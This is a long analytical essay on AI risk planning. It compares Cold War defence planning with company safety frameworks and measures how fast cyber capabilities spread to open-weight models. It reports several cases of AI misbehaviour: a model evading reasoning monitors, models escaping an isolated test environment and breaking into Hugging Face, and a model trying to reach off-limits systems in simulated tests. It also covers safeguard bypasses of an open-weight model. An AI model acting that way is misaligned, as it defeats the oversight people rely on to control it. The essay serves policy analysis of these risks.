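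Gates largely agreed with the first complaint. In 2009 he ended production of the F-22 and began winding down a major Army modernisation programme. He also planned to add about 20,000 soldiers, while the Air Force moved towards drones and propeller aircraft suited to smaller wars. But his 2010 review still tested American forces against a variety of conflicts, and he pointed out that half the budget still went on weapons for conventional threats.

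Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, warned that Gates was neglecting distant dangers. It listed five surprises that narrow planning had missed: the Gulf War, Kosovo, the September 11 attacks, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. The last two happened after Rumsfeld had introduced capabilities-based planning, so they hardly show that it prevents surprises. Cohen adds that Iraq and Afghanistan would probably have gone even worse if Rumsfeld had fully carried out his plans and made the Army much smaller. The magazine's conclusion that planners need some mixture of the two approaches seems fair.

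With AI, the equivalent of the burning house is a dangerous model that is already available. Someone who thinks only about where a capability will be in two years could neglect the filters that protect the public now. Mattis's point about support also has some force here, because a particular model attracts attention that a forecast doesn't. Hersman describes how the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 galvanised American security officials in 2026 and led to new directives and structures.

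She also thinks the response was too narrow. Most of the new measures deal with cyberattacks, and she expects biological risks to come next. Defending against those will require different information and institutions. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which was at the top of Britain's official register of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms, as the COVID-19 virus does. It may therefore be sensible to use a famous model to win support for wider preparations, much as Davis's team used Kuwait in 1979, provided officials remember that the model is only an illustration.

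### More cases than analysts

Planning for a wide range of circumstances takes a lot of work because analysts have to examine more wars, more variations on each war and more ways of fighting it. The old computer models, which mostly simulated two armies wearing each other down, are little help in analysing insurgencies or hostile propaganda. Even the ordinary four-yearly defence reviews had become enormous. Michèle Flournoy, who helped run several of them, told the Senate in 2015 that they involved hundreds of participants and thousands of hours of work without producing the desired result. She thought the 2006 review covered so many issues that it lost focus.

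Davis's simple models make the calculations manageable, but somebody still has to decide which cases to run and what the results mean.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this difficulty almost immediately. They list 65 things a government might need to be able to do and 28 scenarios, divided among biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and dangerous concentrations of power. For each pairing, a rater makes three yes-or-no judgements:

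- whether the measure would meet a need in that scenario
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time
- whether the response would fail without it

The rater then scores how effective the measure would be and how much harm it might do to others. That makes 1,820 pairings and up to 9,100 judgements, even if only one person rates each pairing. The team rated only 13 of the 65 measures, each at most twice, because they ran out of time. They tried using language models as additional raters but say that someone must first compare the results with expert judgement.

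Their early results are encouraging, though they rest on very little data. Measures such as assigning a lead institution and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities. If that result holds, officials wouldn't need to agree on which disaster is most likely before they start. The main exception was a rule that counts only measures that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, general institutional mobilisation qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent.

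A list of scenarios can also become outdated or be unbalanced from the start. In the mid-2000s the US government drew up 15 scenarios for planning its emergency response, and 12 of them were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say the scenarios continued to shape official lists of needs long after the threats had changed. A list of AI scenarios would probably become outdated faster. This may be the most serious of the five criticisms for AI, because AI planners have less time than the Pentagon and currently have far fewer analysts.

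### Is a frontier model like the Soviet Union?

In testing, a frontier model can serve as a bounding threat, much as the Soviet Union did. If the most capable model can't help a novice attack a power grid, weaker general-purpose models probably can't either, so evaluators can learn a good deal by testing the strongest one first. This inference can fail, because a specialised model may be better at one dangerous task and new software can make an old model more capable.

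The shortcut doesn't work for protection. The Pentagon could send tanks bought for Germany to Kuwait, but a developer's safeguards protect only the model they were built for. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the two have the same base model, but Fable has extra safeguards. It passes requests that touch on certain risky subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology, to an older, less capable model. So even within one company, the same capability can come with different protection. Governments that vet models before release can rely partly on a private model's built-in safeguards but, as Lawfare pointed out in 2026, not on an open model's.

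It would therefore be a mistake to treat weaker models as lesser versions of the same problem, as American planners once treated smaller wars. A model a year behind the frontier with no safeguards could easily be more dangerous to the public than the newest model with good ones. Repairs to the grid are more like the tanks, because once a utility fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit it, whichever model they use.

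The labels from the defence debate don't fit AI neatly either. Company safety frameworks set thresholds based on what a model can do, and in that respect they resemble Rumsfeld's capabilities-based policy more than the threat-based one he replaced. But like the older approach, they deal with one case at a time, concentrating on individual models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a developer's thresholds trigger only that developer's measures. If another company's model reaches the same level, the first company's threshold doesn't require a power utility to do anything.

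Davis complained about planning that relies on a few scenarios. By analogy, the problem with model-specific planning would be that it relies on a few suppliers. Defining thresholds more carefully would help with the first criticism but wouldn't fix this problem.

### Danger from a company that must obey the law

The biggest difference between a model and an enemy's weapon is that the model usually has a developer whom a government can regulate. The Pentagon could not order the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank, but the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's release. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a narrow way around the safeguards. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after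 a review.

Hersman compares the process to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they played, and the Stimson Center raises the concern that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike. Still, the process shows that a government can remove a dangerous model from the market almost overnight if the developer is within its reach and hosts the model itself. Cold War planners had no comparable option, which is a good reason not to apply their criticisms of threat-based planning to AI without changes.

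The option is less useful once other suppliers appear. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos* (2026), note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly already shown similar cyber abilities. OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* calls controls on Mythos and Fable a temporary solution at best, and cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be about as good at cybersecurity. An American order can't recall copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. The model then starts to look more like a foreign weapon again, although anyone can obtain it.

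### Months instead of decades

The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. Generous and colleagues say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for building weapons and one for progress in science and technology, and they expect AI to put the two out of sync.

Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that the performance of AI models is doubling every four months. With such a short horizon, planners may know more than the Pentagon did, because they can often name the companies likely to match a new model and reasonably guess when. But technical progress can also be much faster than past trends suggest. Generous and colleagues calculate that from 1994 to 2016, accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that pace, predictions would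 have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how long the mitigation takes. A company can add a filter to its own model fairly quickly, so it can wait for test results and respond to them. A utility that needs several years to replace its control systems has to begin before a model that threatens them appears, while the supplier, the attacker and the date are all still uncertain, which is the situation Davis's method was meant for.

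## How do company safety frameworks tie safeguards to individual models?

Safety frameworks assume that a company can wait for test results and respond to them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

### From a feared attack to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, an account of how a person or an AI system could cause severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, the company can measure it, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The danger must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. The three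 areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

At this step OpenAI considers the world beyond its own models, including who might attack and what they already have. It compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI, so a danger stays on the list even after rivals have built equally capable models.

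OpenAI then turns each threat model into capability thresholds, which apply to one model at a time, along with any tools it uses. A High threshold marks an ability that would significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold marks one that would create an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

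Then the company tests the model. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its testers use the highest settings, the best supporting software they have and a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. If the results are unclear, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies.

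OpenAI still assesses individual models, including existing ones, which it would reassess before releasing their weights or letting customers retrain them. It treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models after release.

A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with safeguards, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one model to the next, so in practice this step partly applies to its whole range of models.

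Finally, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The group also considers other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold, and in some circumstances OpenAI may relax its own safeguards because of them. But the decision is about one OpenAI release, and the process doesn't require anyone to forecast when the same ability will be available elsewhere.

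### Where two companies draw their lines

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has thresholds that resemble OpenAI's in some areas and differ a lot in others.

| Danger | OpenAI's threshold | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with basic technical training | Significant help for people with basic technical training |
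| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do all the engineering itself | A well-funded team could manage without the rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical, as above | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | High: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly doubles the pace of progress |
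| Sabotage by the AI system itself | No threshold of its own, though OpenAI studies several related abilities | An AI system with enough access and skill that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe |

Companies' safety thresholds cover different dangers. A model that could help a novice hack a power grid might well cross OpenAI's High threshold, but that ability alone would not cross any of Anthropic's. Anthropic can still restrict such a model under its other policies, and it put extra cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.

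Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on the overall pace of AI progress more than on any one model. The company would consider it met if progress became twice as fast as the best sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI, and if automation was a plausible cause. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double the rate would bring 9² = 81. Testers can't measure this by testing a single model. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

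### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's first Critical designation, in 2026, shows that a model-specific trigger can prompt safeguards before a model is released or its dangerous abilities are proven. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It began moving work on Astra into isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the weights, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard.

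According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

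By then OpenAI had added several protections. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also set up automated monitors to read the model's reasoning and stop actions that looked unauthorised.

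The monitors have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. These were mostly deliberate attempts to make the monitoring fail, and Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall.

The whole process took less than four weeks and produced protections closely fitted to one product, which a forecast about the spread of hacking ability could hardly have done. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it described the new safeguards in blog posts without first revising the document. Under the framework, the company was also supposed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training but continued smaller-scale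 work under stricter controls. It could reasonably argue that the safeguards were in place before it formally designated the model. Still, the company itself decided when the threshold applied, what the standard required and whether the safeguards met it.

### OpenAI starts to rewrite its framework

In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised, a little more vaguely, to "evolve" the framework.

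One reason was that a model can do damage long before its release. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every case in which a model could use tools.

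OpenAI then began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. The monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they watch. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm or pause the activity. The monitoring requirement covers a class of models, so OpenAI doesn't need to make a new finding about each one.

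On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. It also proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

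By early December OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement, so the April 2025 version remained in force. The changes so far mostly move the trigger from a model's release to its training. Shared limits would go further and apply the same kind of trigger to several companies. A utility would still have to work out for itself when attackers will be able to download something like Astra.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

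Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into increasingly strict packages called AI Safety Levels. The company activated the third level in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February and explained what had gone wrong. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models.

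The other problem was that Anthropic couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most skilled state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

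Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that helps experts develop new biological weapons. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal its model to develop such weapons. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. It will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

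This is a step towards thinking about the world as a whole, because Anthropic now says openly that the total danger depends on many developers. It is also a weaker promise than the earlier policy's commitment to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did.

The second change is a published Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its goals include ambitious research on information security, central records of all important AI development work, and internal testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic can work on these without waiting for a particular model to cross a threshold. This resembles planning ahead for diffusion, but most of the goals concern Anthropic's own systems. The goals are also public targets that the company can change, not firm commitments.

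### Risk Reports cover a company's models together

The third change is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, plus any models used internally that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include any doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

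Anthropic must explain how its models' abilities, the attacks it fears and its safeguards relate to one another, and estimate the risk that remains. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is fairly small compared with other developers'. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

Assessing all of a company's models together could reveal problems that separate assessments miss. Suppose a company puts strong filters on its newest model but leaves an older one with weaker filters available to the same customers. Someone assessing only the newer model might conclude that the danger is under control, but someone assessing both should notice that users can switch to the older one.

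Anthropic must still assess models individually, although it can group similar ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For internal models, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model poses significantly greater risks.

The Risk Report covers one company's models rather than a single model. It includes other developers mainly when Anthropic relies on their behaviour to justify going ahead, in which case Anthropic must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs. A hospital or electricity company could learn a lot from the report about what Anthropic's models can do. But these organisations need to know when an open-weight model will be able to do the same, and the policy doesn't require the report to estimate that date.

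### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a large company's network despite best-practice security. Meta described scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. If it would, Meta committed to stopping development while it looked for adequate protections. If a model gave significant help but didn't make the scenario possible on its own, Meta would delay the release until it had reduced the risk.

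Starting from outcomes helps with planning for diffusion because the outcome is the same whoever supplies the model. A compromised network is just as damaging if the attacker used a Chinese open-weight model. But Meta was still assessing its own model and applying its mitigations to that model. The word "uniquely" in Meta's threshold may also work against planning for diffusion. Once other tools make the same attack possible, a new model no longer uniquely enables it, so the threshold could become harder to reach as the public danger grows.

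Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closer to OpenAI's. In the September 2025 version, the company set "critical capability levels" and tested its models for early signs that they were approaching one. When a model reached a relevant level, the company reviewed the case for its safety before releasing it. For automated AI research, it extended those reviews to large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind and Meta have both since issued newer versions of their frameworks.

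### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

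The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve greatly by copying one another but would still have large gaps. Hardly any company gave a number for how much risk it would accept, specified which abilities would make it pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

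These results are a good reason to doubt that the frameworks were adequate as written, but they don't establish whether model-specific planning is the wrong approach. A company could score much better by setting a numerical risk limit and still look only at its own models. The scores also apply only to the written frameworks, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. Anthropic released version 3 of its framework two months later, so the study couldn't cover the change from single models to regular reports on all of them.

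### Why a particular model is a useful trigger

The main strength of model-specific planning is that it gives people a definite time to act. Anthropic credits its original policy with making safeguards a launch requirement, which pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. A forecast that many people will have a given capability in 18 months rarely stops anyone from launching a product. A model-specific trigger can be useful even when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when OpenAI acted on Astra.

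Having someone clearly responsible also helps. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each Risk Report, employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Nobody has comparable responsibility for the worldwide spread of hacking ability.

This accountability is limited because the company largely writes its own rules, apart from those the law imposes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The people who carry out the rules can change too. Constantin reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that, according to the Financial Times, the team disbanded in July, a few weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this.

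Finally, people can test a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to access off-limits systems in 56 percent of one set of simulated tests. OpenAI then ran the same tests on Astra and recorded no attempts, and it can repeat them whenever it changes the safeguards. By contrast, the only conclusive way to test a prediction that an open-weight model will match Astra by a certain date is to wait, and by then it may be too late to prepare.

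In a separate cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers' tools become widely available. OpenAI is planning for diffusion here, but in advice to governments, not in the framework it uses to decide whether to release a model.

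## How fast do AI capabilities spread, and by what routes?

In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown attributed the spread of AI capabilities mainly to the falling cost of training. That cost is still falling, but most people who use a capable model have never trained one. Training a model from scratch is also a slow way to get a capability.

### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Suppose that training a model with some fixed capability costs *C* today, and that the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it is *C*/*g*ᵗ. A developer with a budget of *b* can afford the capability once the cost has fallen to *b*, which happens after

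*t* = ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*g*) years.

If a capability costs $100 million now and the cost falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with $1 million could afford it after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2, years.

A more realistic *g* combines the growth in computing power per dollar with the decline in the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Chips improve on the first measure by 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Epoch AI's list of models allows a rough estimate of the second. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure that combines results from many benchmarks. The computing power required therefore fell at least 6.4-fold in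 1.8 years, or about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying 2.8 by 1.49 gives a *g* of about 4.2, which shortens the wait to 3.2 years.

This estimate is based on one pair of models, and other pairs give very different results. In May 2025, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the ECI score of Anthropic's three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the computing power. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given score would fall about 4,000-fold in a year, which is hard to believe. The gap probably reflects how efficiently the two companies train models more than it reflects annual progress. The table shows how much the wait depends on *g*.

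| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4.2-fold | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

The formula leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so a small developer would probably wait longer than this.

Open weights shorten the wait sharply because only one developer has to pay for the training. With *g* at 4.2, a company with $30 million could afford the $100 million capability after about ten months. If it then publishes the weights, the developer with $1 million gets the capability more than two years early, and people with no training budget get it too. The wait therefore depends mostly on how soon a well-funded developer that is willing to publish can match the leader.

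### Ways to copy the first model

The first developer has the most control over its own weights, which it can decline to publish. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held the weights back at first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after it released the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They published this work, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

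Someone who steals a model gets the same model the developer has, without paying to train it or waiting for a release. Developers can make theft harder but, as RAND found, can't currently rule it out. A government that stole a model would probably keep the theft secret, so the capability could reach a dangerous user without affecting any public measurement of how fast capabilities spread.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, requires only access to the stronger model's answers. A rival sends that model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer can slow this by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or restricting who can use it.

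It is unclear how much distillation has contributed so far. Nathan Lambert, who follows open-weight models closely, writes in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that it helps them keep pace on key benchmarks "to some extent, but not necessarily substantially". The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did badly at building exploits, programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. If the stronger models had refused to show such work, Moonshot would have had little to copy. But Moonshot may simply not have trained Kimi K3 much on exploits. Test scores can't settle the question, but records of who sent which prompts to the stronger models might.

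Published methods also help rivals catch up. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai built GLM-5.2 with a modified version of DeepSeek's "sparse attention", a technique that reduces the processing a model needs for long inputs. A developer that keeps its own methods secret can't stop other companies from publishing theirs.

### Ways to manage without it

Rivals can also reach the same capability independently. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Anthropic had no obvious way to prevent this.

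No single developer can stop chips from getting cheaper or algorithms from getting more efficient, though governments can restrict who buys the best chips. A chip shortage may well have slowed Chinese companies, but it hasn't kept them far behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

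Finally, people can get more out of a model that already exists. Aisle, an AI security company, claimed in June that its software for directing AI agents was already beating Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells security products, so this isn't strong evidence. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a clearer example. Researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex retry the hacking tasks it had failed, with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. At first the model could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With the larger budget, it could complete half of those that take 10.5 hours.

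Further training can improve capabilities even more. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training, according to SemiAnalysis. On ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100 percent, GLM-5.2 scored between 21 and 24 percent in government tests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, which came out about two months later. Different test conditions might explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. A developer can limit further training on its own servers, but once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try it.

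### Recent measurements

Evaluators usually measure the diffusion lag for open weights by taking an open-weight model and finding when a closed model first did equally well. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year in February 2026, and later estimates are more precise.

Epoch AI used the ECI to compare the general ability of open-weight and closed models, and found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent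 of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and the gap grows to six months if the open-weight model's main score has to be higher. On average the closed models led by 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a larger gap that spring. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months before it, and its cyber ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months before it. CAISI combines benchmarks with a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability.

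Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate for hacking the same month, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, each model had five attempts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.
- On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, each model had to work through up to 32 steps on its own. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

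AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

GLM-5.3 came out after these tests. In October, Barry placed it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on a version of the ECI made up of cyber benchmarks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

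Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures for general ability, from 3 December. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

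| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | February | General | Less than a year |
| CAISI | April | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
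| Raschka | December | General | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

The table doesn't reliably show a trend, because the evaluators used different tests and different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. They also generally compared models that were already available to customers. Companies may have had stronger models privately for some time, so the full lag from a capability's first appearance is probably longer. The table's figures may still be more useful to a utility than the full lag, since a utility often can't learn about a capability until a company announces it.

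### Why the lag depends on the task

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, sometimes without making them equally good at similar work. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78 percent.

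Other tests have become too easy. Every model scored at least 95 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which makes the gap look negligible. But a small gap can matter much more in an attack on a company network, which takes many steps and where one failure can end the attempt. For example, a model that succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time would complete all 32 steps of an attack in about 52 percent of attempts, while a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time would do so in only about 19 percent.

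The lag differs especially widely between finding flaws and exploiting them. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Kimi K3 had done worse still in a joint British and American test a few weeks earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Someone who looked only at flaw-finding might conclude that the lag had disappeared.

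A dangerous ability can also spread faster than general ability. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber by CAISI's measure, probably in part because hacking draws heavily on programming. Lambert notes that developers can use public code to improve their models' programming, while improving them is harder in fields such as medicine or law.

A sudden jump at the frontier makes past lags a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. If open-weight models had kept to their usual pace, they would have taken about seven months longer than usual to match it. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived", but Barry's estimate appears to put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3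 can also build complete exploits, but apparently not as well as Mythos Preview.

The lag also matters less to people whom the stronger models refuse to help. CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American frontier models stopped those models from helping.

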